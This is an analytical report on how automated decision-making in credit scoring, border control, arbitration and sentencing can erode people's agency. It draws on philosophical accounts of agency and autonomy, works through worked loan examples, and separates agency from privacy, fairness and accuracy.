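# Loss of human agency as a regulatory concern in automated decision-making beyond the workplace

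## Automated decisions outside the workplace

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to produce a score or recommendation on which the decision is based. Banks grant and refuse loans this way, and benefit offices use software to work out who may claim and how much they receive. Health insurers use it when deciding which treatments to pay for. Border systems identify travellers who have overstayed, and some police forces try to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Online platforms remove posts, suspend accounts and choose what each user sees next, mostly without human review. Employers also use such systems to hire and manage workers, but this report excludes employment, which has its own law and literature.

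Much of this software is simple. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, states in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that an automated decision need not involve artificial intelligence. The ICO uses the term more narrowly than above, for decisions that have significant effects and no meaningful human involvement; "solely automated decision" is a clearer name for these. Its examples include a hospital system that sorts arriving patients by urgency and an insurer that sets a driver's premium from the tone of their social media posts. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO gives the example of a welfare system that calculates a person's benefit, an amount that may determine whether that person can rent a home.

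Unlike the other automated decisions discussed here, recommendations involve no application or refusal, but they can still matter. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the regulator's draft lists recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating among the decisions that may count as significant.

### A loan application, step by step

Credit is probably the easiest setting to follow, because the procedure is old and the firms publish a fair amount about it. Suppose someone applies online to a bank for a car loan. They moved house ten months ago and joined the electoral register at the new address. They have one credit account, and they missed several payments on it while in hospital. The bank buys a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have paid their debts, and refuses the loan based on that score. This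 example follows the procedure in Equifax's *Understanding your credit information and how lenders use it*, a guide for British consumers from one of the country's three main bureaus.

Credit bureaus often develop the scoring model themselves, though specialist firms also act as developers. The bureau holds the records and sells the score. The bank is the deployer, meaning that it uses the system to make its decisions. A reviewer is a member of the bank's staff who can check, approve or override the output. The applicant is the affected person, whom data protection law calls the data subject. Equifax stresses that bureaus do not make credit decisions and that only the lender knows why it refused. A refused applicant therefore has to go to the bank for the reasons and to the bureau for the records.

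Data collection starts long before the application. Lenders report to the bureau, usually every month, whether their customers have paid, and the bureau adds public records such as court judgments and insolvencies. An account stays on file for six years after it closes or defaults. Not every lender reports to every bureau, so the three British bureaus can hold different files on the same person. The applicant has some power at this stage. They can ask for a free copy of the file, get the bureau to correct mistakes, and add a statement (a "notice of correction" in British law) about the time in hospital. The notice matters because a lender that finds one should have a person read the file. But Equifax notes that many people check their reports only after a refusal, by which time the bank has already used the data.

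The developer then creates a rule that turns the file into a number, by looking in past customers' records for the entries that tended to go with missed payments and assigning points to each kind of entry. SCHUFA, Germany's largest bureau, describes its method as assigning a person to statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. The applicant has no part in this step. Their conduct supplies the entries in their file, but the points for each entry depend on how other people with similar files behaved.

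Equifax gives a made-up scorecard that is small enough to work through by hand.

| Entry in the file | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 200 |
| On the electoral register for under 1 year / 1–5 years / over 5 years | 20 / 40 / 60 |
| No credit accounts | 15 |
| 1–2 accounts / 3 or more accounts with every payment on time | 30 / 60 |
| 1–2 accounts / 3 or more accounts with missed payments | −30 / −60 |

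The applicant scores 200 + 20 − 30 = 190, and the outcome depends on the thresholds the lender chooses. In the example, the lender typically accepts applicants at 255 or more, refers those between 235 and 250 to a member of staff, and declines those under 230, so this applicant is refused. With every payment on time, they would have scored 250 and a person would have looked at the application. With the missed payments but more than five years on the register, they would have scored exactly 230. The example gives no outcome for that score, which is neither under 230 nor in the band for staff review. This is surely an oversight in a teaching example, but somebody at a real lender has to decide how to treat a score of 230, and applicants would have no reason to know that this choice existed.

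An applicant who falls below one lender's threshold still has one practical option, which is to apply to another. Lenders use different scorecards and pass marks, so one may accept a file that another has refused. However, each full application leaves a record on the credit file that other lenders can see, and several within a short time may lower the applicant's chances.

Once a score has been compared with the threshold, the lender refuses or accepts the application, or offers a smaller loan or a higher interest rate. Lenders have decent reasons to automate this step. Equifax argues that scorecards are faster and more consistent than individual judgments, which vary from person to person and from day to day. Upstart (2026), an American company whose models more than 100 banks and credit unions use, reported 574,089 new loans in the third quarter of 2026 and says that over 90% of its loans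 go through with no human intervention on its part. That percentage covers only people who got a loan, so it doesn't show how many of those refused had a person look at their case.

A British applicant whom an automated process has refused can ask for the main reasons and require the lender to reconsider by hand, though Equifax warns that the outcome may be the same. Applicants who don't ask get no review. One reviewer might take the hospital stay into account by asking for the discharge letter, see that payments resumed afterwards and override the score. Another might have only the score of 190 and a policy of declining everything under 230. The campaign group Privacy International, in *We may challenge consequential decisions*, regards a decision as automated in practice if the person making it cannot critically assess the score behind it. The applicant receives a letter either way and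 has little means of telling which kind of review took place.

### Rules, scores and language models

The bank in this case uses a statistical score. Other systems use a fixed rule or a language model, and the method affects what a person can do about the result.

The EU's Entry/Exit System applies a fixed rule that most visitors from outside the EU may spend up to 90 days in any 180 in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. According to EUR-Lex's *The European Union's Entry/Exit System*, the system records each entry and exit, calculates how long the visitor may stay and alerts member states when the time runs out. The European Commission's *Entry/Exit System* page gives 10 April 2026 as the date for the system to fully replace passport stamps.

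Travellers can check a count of their days, but that helps only if the recorded dates are right. In November 2026, Pasola's *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban* reported for the consumer group Which? that growing numbers of British travellers were complaining of being falsely accused of overstaying. Frommer's' *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You for Overstaying* describes the best-known case, that of the novelist Jojo Moyes, who had spent 23 days in the Schengen area over six months. The system had no record of her leaving Portugal after a trip in May, so it kept counting. When she landed in Marseille in October, a senior border officer warned her that she risked a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she tried to enter again before sorting the matter out. She hired an immigration lawyer, and the Portuguese authorities asked for a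 lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of departure, such as boarding cards. Dozens of complaints to a consumer group cannot establish the system's error rate, but Moyes's case shows that a traveller may have to prove an exit that the authorities failed to record.

A statistical score is hard to contest because the prediction concerns a group, so the person has no single fact to disprove. SCHUFA's new score, in force since 17 March 2026, is a good test of this because the credit bureau set out to make it as open as possible. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that it replaced about 250 data points with twelve criteria. The points for each criterion are public and add up to a score between 100 and 999, so people can calculate their own.

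One of the twelve criteria is the age of the current address. According to SCHUFA's *Age of the current address*, a stay of under seven months earns no points, and the points rise in steps to 94 after 20 years. The bureau's reason is that its statistics show a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who have moved recently. That may well be true of the group, but the effect on one person can be considerable. Expatica's *Credit score in Germany* lists 776 as the lowest "outstanding" score and 709 to 775 as "good". A person with 776 points who moves after 20 years at one address drops to 682, which is only "acceptable", without having missed a bill. They can see exactly why their score fell, but they could have avoided it only by not moving.

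*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the national federation of German consumer advice centres, describes similar complaints that the centres received between March and May 2026. One consumer with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. Another, who wanted to correct the recorded age of an address, would have had to pay for an official certificate. Others asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score and received only general information. Some felt forced to consider the effect on their score before changing their bank or electricity supplier. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such problems are. According to SCHUFA figures cited by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same band, 9% moved to a higher one and 8% to a lower one. If the 8% held for all 68 million people on file, more than five million would have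 moved to a lower band. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reports that about a quarter of the companies that bought its older scores have adopted the new, open one, and the rest have until the end of 2028 to switch.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, read and write ordinary text, so they can handle material that doesn't fit a scorecard, such as a hospital letter. The American Arbitration Association (now AAA-ICDR), a private body that settles disputes out of court, introduced a tool of this kind in late 2025. It trained its "AI arbitrator" on its own past awards in construction cases and refined it with examples labelled by experts. According to *The AI Arbitrator*, by lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke, the tool takes the written submissions in a two-party construction dispute and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits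 and signs. Unlike the loan applicant and the traveller, the parties have a choice: the tool is used only if both opt in, and otherwise the case goes ahead in the traditional way.

Agents are systems, often built around a language model, that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A 2026 overview on the legal site Mondaq suggests that as outputs become harder to predict and reproduce, businesses also find it harder to document the system's role in a decision and explain individual results. The overview adds that language models increasingly handle intermediate steps even where a rule or an older model still produces the final answer. At a bank, for example, a language model might read an applicant's payslips before the scoring, or condense their complaint into three lines for a reviewer. If the summary left out a relevant detail, such as a hospital stay, the reviewer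 would have no reason to look for it.

### The concern

Even if the lender treats the loan applicant accurately and lawfully, the applicant may have no effective part in the decision. In such a case, the bureau's file is correct because the payments really were late, and the model predicts well because people with such files default more often. The bank has given its main reasons, and a reviewer has confirmed the refusal, as the legal limits on decisions by machines alone may require. Nobody has leaked the applicant's data or discriminated against them. Yet other people chose the criteria, the points and the pass mark, and the one thing the applicant wanted somebody to consider made no difference at any stage. The concern here is human agency, meaning a person's effective power to make choices, act on them and influence what others decide about their life.

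## What human agency means and whose agency is at stake

Human agency combines two effective powers, to act and to influence what others decide, and a person can have one without the other. People act when they apply for a loan, buy a car or fly to Portugal. They have influence when something they tell a bank or a border officer can change what the bank or the officer does. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which accompanies its treaty on artificial intelligence, defines agency as the capacity to form an opinion and act on it, and influence as the capacity to affect decisions that others make on one's behalf. The report draws this distinction with respect to democracy, where it is natural enough. It is less natural for a loan applicant, who can act on a choice to buy a car only if the bank decides in their favour, so it makes sense to count both powers as agency.

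An applicant who may write to the bank, but whose letter nobody will read, has no effective power. But having effective power does not guarantee the result. The legal philosopher William Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, points out that a capacity can be real even though a person sometimes tries and fails. A bank that reads the hospital's discharge letter, weighs it and still refuses the loan has closed off one of the applicant's options, but it has not shut them out of the decision.

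Lucy starts from what people ask for in ordinary life. Women in obstetric care, people in social care and victims of crime make roughly the same request, which is to know what is happening and to take part in it as co-authors. When officials or experts fail to consult them, they feel disrespected and say they have no control. They can object even if the treatment was medically correct or the prosecution succeeded.

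### Agency and autonomy

Many people use "agency" and "autonomy" as synonyms. The philosopher Carina Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, treats agency as one part of autonomy, which is a person's effective capacity to govern themselves. The other part, authenticity, is internal and requires that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency is external and requires that the person can act on those beliefs and values and has meaningful options.

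Either can fail without the other. Suppose an advertiser manipulates someone into wanting a car they would never otherwise have considered, and a bank lends them the money. The buyer has agency, but it is doubtful that the wish they act on is their own. The applicant with the missed payments wants a car for their own reasons and cannot get one.

Prunkl lists four ways in which AI could reduce agency. People may lose opportunities, as when a biased system keeps them from health care, or lose basic freedoms, for example through large-scale surveillance. They may lose the competence to make decisions if they routinely leave them to machines. A system may also override their wishes for their own good, which is paternalism. Prunkl suggests that regulators ask whether using a system limits basic liberties or opportunities, or prevents people from carrying out decisions of practical importance to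 their lives. To answer this, someone has to decide which options and freedoms are essential and which trade-offs between them are acceptable.

Authenticity depends on whether the system distorts a person's beliefs, motives or decisions without justification. Prunkl favours a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Regulators therefore cannot judge authenticity from users' behaviour alone and have to find out whether users endorse their choices on reflection.

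Prunkl's agency question doesn't work well for the car loan. The refusal limits an opportunity, but so would a refusal by a bank manager who had spent an hour going through the applicant's circumstances. The question is mostly about what a person can do after the decision, so the definition also has to include influence to cover whether anyone listened beforehand.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a prominent review of evidence for governments, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency, as Prunkl does. It adds competence (understanding, planning and self-regulation), which supports both. It also notes that no consensus definition of autonomy exists for people's dealings with AI, which is one reason AI's effects on autonomy are hard to measure.

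Lucy separates agency from autonomy more sharply. On what Lucy calls the "thin view", an agent knows something of the world and its institutions, deliberates about them and acts in them, and has some control over how it does so. Many animals would probably qualify. Autonomy is more demanding because Lucy, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, takes it to be the ability to step back from one's wants and decide which of them to act on. Someone who follows every impulse without asking whether they endorse it can be a very capable agent without being autonomous. A person who has chosen a life of pure contemplation while others feed and house them is autonomous but does almost nothing in the world, which Lucy calls "skimmed" autonomy. "Full-fat" autonomy consists of realising one's considered wants in the world, and it does require agency.

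The disagreement with Prunkl seems smaller than it first appears, because what Prunkl calls autonomy is close to Lucy's full-fat kind. Still, Lucy's version is useful for regulation, because if agency doesn't depend on well-considered motives, an applicant who wants a car on a whim has the same claim to a hearing as one who has thought about it for a year.

### When people cannot disobey

Lucy's main concern is what happens to agency when technology replaces legal rules. Law usually works by telling people what the standard is and penalizing those who break it. This assumes that people can understand a rule, think about it and control their conduct, so law depends on agency even as it restrains it. The alternative, which the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls "technological management", is to design products, places or processes so that the unwanted act cannot happen. To slow traffic, for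 example, a regulator could set a speed limit and penalize drivers who exceed it, or have manufacturers build cars that cannot exceed it. With such cars, it no longer matters whether drivers know the limit or choose to comply. Fences and safes have always worked this way, but networked devices could extend the method to much of daily life.

Lucy concedes that the speed-limited car is hard to object to, since it would save lives and spare the courts a great many cases. To see what would be lost on a larger scale, Lucy imagines replacing most of private law with technology. Contracts would execute themselves, virtual boundaries would keep people off others' property, and a tamper-proof digital register would settle who owns what. If everything else in society stayed the same, there would apparently be less human agency. For instance, nobody would decide whether to perform a contract, and people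 would have no chance to use their capacity to contest a record unless the designers had allowed for questions.

The point about records applies to the EU's Entry/Exit System, which had no record of the novelist Jojo Moyes leaving Portugal. Moyes could hire a lawyer and send in proof because an officer had to act on the faulty record before it could lead to a travel ban. An automatic gate that stayed shut for anyone whose day count exceeded 90 would have enforced the same rule without anyone there for her to persuade.

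Lucy considers three objections to the claim that agency would shrink. One is that people freed from tedious choices about contracts and driving might use their agency on better things. Lucy accepts that this could happen but doubts it will, because the companies behind the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. This prediction is about particular firms, and a government that built such systems with more care could prove it wrong.

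A stranger objection is that agency would move to the machines, so the total might not fall. On the thin view, software that observes its surroundings and acts on them is an agent, even if it only turns on the heating or calculates a benefit. Lucy replies that a transfer of agency from people to software can be a loss even if the total is unchanged, because people, and quite possibly animals, have value regardless of their usefulness to others, whereas tools are valuable only for their use.

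Others doubt that anyone can measure agency. Lucy answers with the work of Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter, two political philosophers who argue that freedom is measurable. In their formula, a person's overall freedom is the number of kinds of action open to them, divided by the number that are either open to them or closed off by other people. Lucy adapts an example of Carter's with three actions: walking down a street, taking a neighbour's glass of orange juice and drinking it, and walking away. If a virtual boundary keeps one person from the juice, that person can do two of the three things and scores 2/3, while someone without the restriction can do all three and scores 1. Lucy admits that the calculation would be very difficult for a real society.

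The loan applicant ends up without a car whether or not the bank listened, so a count like this would be the same either way unless it included putting one's case to somebody who can act on it.

The orange juice example also shows the argument's main weakness, which is that the lost opportunity was an opportunity to steal. Lucy recognises this. We can regret losing the ability to break the law only if agency is valuable however people use it, and the article does little to establish that. Someone who values agency only for its good uses can accept the speed-limited car without regret. This weakness matters less for automated decisions about people, which mostly threaten the ability to explain, object and correct a record, and few would call that ability worthless. Lucy's argument rests on a thought experiment and two deliberately simplified models of regulation, so it explains how agency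 could be lost but doesn't measure how much has been lost in any actual legal system.

### Whose agency

When a bank automates its lending, the applicant may lose agency, and so may the employee whose judgement an automated score replaces. The public can lose it too, because citizens decide through legislatures and regulators how banks may treat people. Whether a whole society could lose control of its affairs is a larger question about the public's agency. Discussions of "human" agency often don't make clear whose agency is at stake.

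Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, reviews research on human oversight and finds that it usually examines whether a judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement with a machine's help. Ji argues that the central question is whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji also notes that much of the power is exercised earlier, when designers turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. For example, neither the reviewer nor the applicant had any part in setting the points on the car-loan scorecard.

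Professionals can lose skills when they work with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it. This is only one study, but it illustrates how separate the interests of clinicians and patients can be. The clinicians lost some of their skill, while their patients had as much say in their treatment as before.

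A measure can protect the agency of one party and do nothing for the others. Suppose the bank gives its reviewers full authority to override the score. They could then use their own judgement, but a reviewer may act on a hunch without writing to the applicant, and so never learn about the hospital stay. Suppose instead that the bank programs its software to treat missed payments as paid on time if the customer uploads a discharge letter covering those dates. The applicant could then raise their score from 190 to 250, out of the range for automatic refusal, but no employee would gain any say in how much the letter counts. Or suppose that Parliament, after a public debate, bans lenders from scoring how long people have been on the electoral register. The public would have exercised its agency over the criteria, but the missed payments would still count against this applicant, and nobody at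 the bank would have to hear why they happened.

### What policy documents mean by "human autonomy"

Prunkl found that AI guidelines widely call for protecting human autonomy but use the term to mean different things. The European Commission's expert group wants people to be free from "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", which is mainly a matter of authenticity. The OECD refers to a "capacity for human determination". Other documents call for control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them, or for people to keep the power to decide, and these are closer to agency. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and a European Commission white paper leave the term undefined. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) notes that European regulations also often use "autonomy" without an agreed definition.

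More recent work on AI risk still combines several concerns under one label. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that used the category "loss of human agency and autonomy". The category covers people delegating key decisions to AI, AI making decisions that reduce human control, and possible results such as people feeling disempowered or becoming mentally enfeebled. Two experts raised problems quite different from being refused a loan. One commented on dependence on the tools of two dominant companies, and the other on losing track of millions of interacting AI agents.

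*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same category, and the company statements filed under it differ just as much. IBM is concerned about individuals' ability to think critically and make their own choices. Salesforce warns that software may send emails that a sales manager has not approved, so the person losing control works for the deployer. Palantir wants to preserve moral agency and culpability, which presumably means that there should be someone to hold responsible.

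Each of these meanings calls for a different rule. Prunkl compares protecting internet users from fraudulent manipulation with ensuring that the passenger of a driverless car has authority over most of its functions. A legislature could do either and reasonably claim to have protected human autonomy, while leaving the other problem untouched. The choice of meaning also affects who should carry the duty. One expert in the survey rated developers of general-purpose AI as primarily responsible, because they set the design and constraints that determine how much autonomy people keep. That is plausible for a chatbot, but in the loan case the bank chose the pass mark and decided whether anyone would read the letter, so a duty on the developer alone would miss much of the problem.

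### Four hard cases

Machines may not always be the cause when people lose agency in automated decisions. The definition can be tested on cases where there may be no loss, or where a machine seems to make little difference.

Suppose a benefits office's software finds from tax records that a pensioner qualifies for an extra payment, and pays the correct amount without an application. The pensioner has more money and so more options, but had no say. Whether they lost influence depends on what would have happened if they had objected, because agency is a capacity and, as Lucy observes, people need not always use it. If the pensioner could have declined the payment or corrected the record, they kept their power and had no reason to use it. If the office would have ignored them, they lacked that power all along and the good result hid this. They might well have wanted to object, for instance if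 the payment reduced another benefit. An official could also make the payment without asking, but software that can search everyone's records makes unrequested decisions much easier to make.

A lottery for school places or visas is a harder case for the definition. Entrants have no influence over the draw, whereas the loan applicant's own payments at least affected the score. Yet it would be odd for a losing entrant to complain that nobody had listened to them, because the draw rests on no judgement about them that could be corrected or explained. The bank judged the applicant a bad risk, and the applicant had information that bore on that judgement. People therefore have much stronger grounds to complain about a loss of influence when the decision rests on a claim about them that they could have answered. The public may even choose a lottery because it distrusts officials' judgement, and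 that choice exercises the public's agency while reducing that of officials. Automating the draw again makes no difference, because entrants have no more influence over a drum of numbered balls than over a random number generator.

When a person freely hands a choice to an AI assistant and can take it back, it is less clear that they lose anything. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from 2026, defines delegation as action under a mandate that the person can revoke. If the person keeps no authority, the delegation is over and the system is autonomous, wherever its goals came from. On this account, someone who asks an assistant to find them a car loan has used their agency, much as they would by hiring a broker. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, is stricter. In one test, a user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether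 to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The preferred response is to hand the decision back, on the grounds that the user should be the ultimate source of their own actions. But the test is based on the assumption that current language models should not make such decisions in a brief exchange, so it is not evidence that users who delegate them are worse off.

Revocable authority also has practical limits. If an assistant sends full applications to six lenders, the user can dismiss it the next day, but the six records stay on their credit file. The user may also gradually stop forming judgements of their own. In a speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker calls this "autocomplete for life". The speaker defines agency as being able to take effective means to one's ends, and says a person loses autonomy when their judgement is no longer their own. In those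 terms, heavy delegation could increase a person's agency while eroding their authenticity. People can also rely too heavily on a human adviser. The main difference is range, since a mortgage broker handles mortgages and an assistant might handle nearly everything.

People can also lose agency without a machine, when a human clerk applies a rigid rule without listening. A bank employee with a printed scorecard and orders to decline every application scoring under 230 would refuse the car loan for the same reason as the software and leave the same letter unread. By Ji's standard, the applicant would have no more room to question the employee's decision than the software's.

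Lucy's contrast between rules and technology helps to explain one remaining difference. The bank's policy is a rule that the clerk can break, and some clerks will read the letter anyway and take it to a manager. Scoring software offers no such chance unless its designers provide for it. But the applicant cannot demand or rely on a clerk's help, and a clerk who bends the rule for one customer may do so out of favouritism. Because the choice to break the rule belongs to the clerk, it adds to the clerk's agency and gives the applicant only a chance of a better outcome. Where offices already followed rigid rules, automation has removed little besides that chance, and a law aimed only at machines would do nothing for applicants whose cases clerks still handle.

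## How agency differs from privacy, fairness and accuracy

Most debate about automated decisions concerns privacy, fairness or accuracy, and a bank can satisfy all three while ignoring everything an applicant has to say. Privacy means a person's control over who collects information about them and what the collectors do with it. Fairness means that no group fares worse than another without a good reason. Accuracy means correct results, so a credit score is accurate if people with low scores default more often than people with high ones. These definitions are narrow, and some writers broaden one of them to include agency.

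### One failure at a time

In four hypothetical versions of the earlier case, the bank refuses the car loan to the applicant who scored 190 after missing payments while in hospital. Only one thing goes wrong in each version.

In one version, the applicant's only complaint is about privacy. The bank bought their browsing history from a data broker without any legal basis, but the score is still accurate and works equally well for every group, and a reviewer with authority to override it reads the discharge letter before refusing.

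In another case, the bank obtained its data lawfully and the score predicts well, but applicants from one ethnic group need 235 points while everyone else needs 185. A reviewer reads this applicant's letter too, but starts from the higher threshold. An applicant from a different group with the same file and letter would have got the car loan.

The bank could also rely on a score fitted to records so old that it barely predicts who will repay. Its mistakes fall evenly on every group. A reviewer listens to the applicant and could override the score, but has no better way to tell who will repay, and refuses someone who would have made every payment.

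In the remaining version, the bank gets all of this right, as it did in the original story: its data are lawful, the score predicts default well, and no group fares worse than another. But this time nobody reviews the refusal. The software declines everyone under 230, and the letter truthfully names the missed payments but gives no address for a reply. Nothing the applicant does now can undo payments they have already missed. (The example assumes a country whose law does not require a review.)

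| What goes wrong | Privacy | Fairness | Accuracy | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank buys browsing history unlawfully | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One ethnic group faces a higher pass mark | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The score barely predicts repayment | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| The applicant has nothing to say or do | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Even if the bank deleted the browsing history, set a single pass mark and refitted the score, the applicant in the bottom row would receive the same letter. In practice, a bad system usually fails in several columns at once, which is partly why people confuse the concerns. The table shows only that agency can fail alone. Someone could still argue that the applicant has no grounds for complaint if the refusal is lawful, even-handed and accurate.

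### Why the applicant may still have a complaint

The philosophers Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that people's capacity to run their own lives gives them a right to do so and gives everyone else a duty to respect it, which only a weightier duty can override. Protecting autonomy is therefore a separate aim from fairness, although it is closely tied to privacy, transparency and dignity. In the loan case, fairness concerns how applicants are treated relative to one another, but the bank owes the duty to respect autonomy to each applicant, so a bank that disregarded every applicant's autonomy equally would still be in breach. The software itself has no duties, but its designers and users ought to make it leave people room to govern themselves.

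Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, also complain that writing on the ethics of these systems concentrates on bias and harm. *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*, which opens their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), describes a real case close to the bottom row. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after somebody fired a shotgun from a stolen car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The court had ordered a report on him that included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending by a method its maker keeps private. The scores rated him high risk. The report included a warning against using them to decide the severity of a sentence, but the judge referred to them and imposed prison terms totalling sixteen and a half years.

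Rubel and colleagues think that Loomis would plausibly have received the same sentence without the software. He is also White, and COMPAS appears to disadvantage Black defendants, so the scores probably did not expose him to racial discrimination. Rubel and colleagues argue that the court wronged him anyway. The match with the bottom row is imperfect, because Loomis could put his case to a judge and nobody can be sure what sentence he would have received without the software. But he couldn't examine how the score was calculated and respond to it.

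A later chapter, *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, further examines what the wrong might be. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her apartment complex checked his criminal record with CrimSAFE, a screening product for landlords. CrimSAFE flagged a disqualifying record without giving the date, charge or outcome, even to the manager, who turned him away. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The refusal harmed the Arroyos and rested on an error, but Rubel and colleagues also identify a separate "informational wrong". Carmen did not know what her son had supposedly done, so she could neither dispute it nor understand what had happened.

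Rubel and colleagues distinguish practical agency, which is acting effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, which is understanding and judging one's own situation. Both give people a claim to information, though other interests can outweigh it. The practical claim applies when a system has restricted someone in an important part of life and the information would help them correct or soften the effects. The cognitive claim requires only that the stakes be high, so it holds even when the person can no longer do anything about the effects. They add a claim to correct false information.

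In the bottom row, the file contains nothing false, and knowing more about the system would not get the applicant the loan. These principles therefore leave the applicant with only a claim to an explanation, which the bank's letter has arguably met. The book's more general test is whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it. That depends partly on whether the system judges them on matters for which they are responsible, and people are not responsible for a hospital stay. But the bank could meet this objection by programming the software to disregard payments missed in hospital, without hearing from the applicant. A claim to be heard needs the broader duty that Laitinen and Sahlgren describe, under which the bank must treat the applicant as someone with reasons of their own.

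Rubel and colleagues consider the objection that such rights would be expensive for organisations to provide and that most people would never use them. They compare these rights with medical consent, where few patients decline treatment but doctors still owe them the information. They concede that cost weakens a claim and that higher stakes strengthen it. The comparison works better for information than for a hearing, because a leaflet costs a hospital much less than a trained reviewer costs a bank.

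### Can one of the other concerns absorb agency?

Regulators do not need a separate concept of agency if it only renames one of the other concerns. The legal scholar Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, comes closest to treating agency as privacy. Hildebrandt argues that people form their identities through the ways others address them and by resisting those descriptions, so no description is ever final. Software can work only on data about a person, and the same person can always be turned into data in several ways, each producing a different picture. People develop agency by steering among these possible identities. An organisation that arranges their surroundings around one picture narrows the choice, which can diminish their agency even if the inferences are correct. Hildebrandt calls what privacy must protect the "incomputable self". The proposed remedies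 include a right to reject computation, or to be computed differently, and a duty on organisations to explore other models of the same person and open them to challenge.

This explains the bottom row, because the bank has treated the number 190 as if it were the applicant. But "privacy" now fails in the top row as well, for an unrelated reason. The applicant whose browsing history the bank bought wants the bank to know less, while the applicant nobody heard wants it to know about the hospital. A regulator who classed both complaints as privacy would have to separate them again before deciding what to do.

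Hildebrandt does not reject machine learning, but other writers have argued that any decision based on group statistics treats people as objects. Laitinen and Sahlgren disagree, arguing that everyone has to generalise and that a decision can treat someone as an individual if it considers the morally important facts in enough detail. The applicant objects to what the bank left out, and might accept a statistical score that included the hospital stay.

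Due process is a more promising candidate. It requires an authority to follow a proper procedure before acting against someone, which usually means giving reasons and hearing their side. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that lending decisions were seldom left to one person's judgement even before automation. Formal rules and several members of staff shaped them, as in any bureaucracy. Bureaucracies often give people a chance to challenge and correct decisions, which automation can remove. On this view, the bottom row describes a bank without due process and needs no separate name.

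That is mostly right about influence, but a procedure can be complete and still have no effect on the result. Suppose the bank does print an address, and an employee opens and acknowledges every letter but declines everyone under 230, as instructed. If this counts as due process, then due process doesn't secure agency. If it doesn't count, because a hearing must be able to change the result, then we are judging the procedure by whether it gives people influence. Legal due process also has limited reach. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that American government bodies must often have a rational basis for their decisions, whereas private companies are often free to decide arbitrarily.

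Due process does little to protect the other half of agency, the power to act. If somebody stays in an unsuitable flat to avoid lowering their SCHUFA score, the score has narrowed their options, but there is no procedural defect, because the rule on moving house is public and the bureau applies it correctly.

The remaining reduction treats agency as a means to accuracy. People should have a say because they know things that the software doesn't. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor who visited a disabled person to decide on a state-provided caregiver and recorded no foot problems, although the person was an amputee. A better form would have fixed this without a hearing. On this view, the complaint in the bottom row of the table is also about accuracy. The score predicts well for the group, but the discharge letter might have shown that this applicant was a better risk than their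 score suggested.

Suppose the bank checks its records and finds that people who missed payments in hospital default exactly as often as everyone else with the same score. The letter then adds nothing to the prediction, and if agency were only a means to accuracy, the applicant would have lost nothing. But instead of arguing that they would repay, the applicant might have wanted to argue that a bank should not hold illness against people, and no prediction can answer that. Hildebrandt similarly separates explaining a decision from justifying it, since a court may not convict a defendant on the ground that an accurate algorithm points to guilt, even if everyone understands how the algorithm works. The conviction needs legal reasons, which the defendant can dispute.

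Still, the accuracy view is right that a hearing is worth less if it cannot improve the result, and a bank may reasonably spend less on such a hearing. People who care only about results will probably remain unconvinced that it is worth anything, and more data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what has value.

### Where the aims conflict

If a bank protects agency by giving its reviewers discretion, its lending may become less fair. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, bureaucracies adopted fixed rules partly because individual officials were subjective and inconsistent. A reviewer who can override the score can show favouritism, and two people with identical files may get different answers. If the exceptions tend to favour one ethnic group, the bank has protected agency but made its lending unfair. It is an empirical question how often reviewers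 correct mistakes and how often they introduce new ones.

A uniform rule avoids this problem but leaves no room for a fact that its designers did not foresee. However, the same chapter draws on the work of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that inconsistent decisions also prevent people from planning their lives. An applicant who knows how many points each entry earns can work towards a loan, but cannot plan around the mood of whoever reviews the file. Fixed rules therefore tend to protect the power to act, while discretion tends to protect influence, so a bank may have to trade one part of agency against the other.

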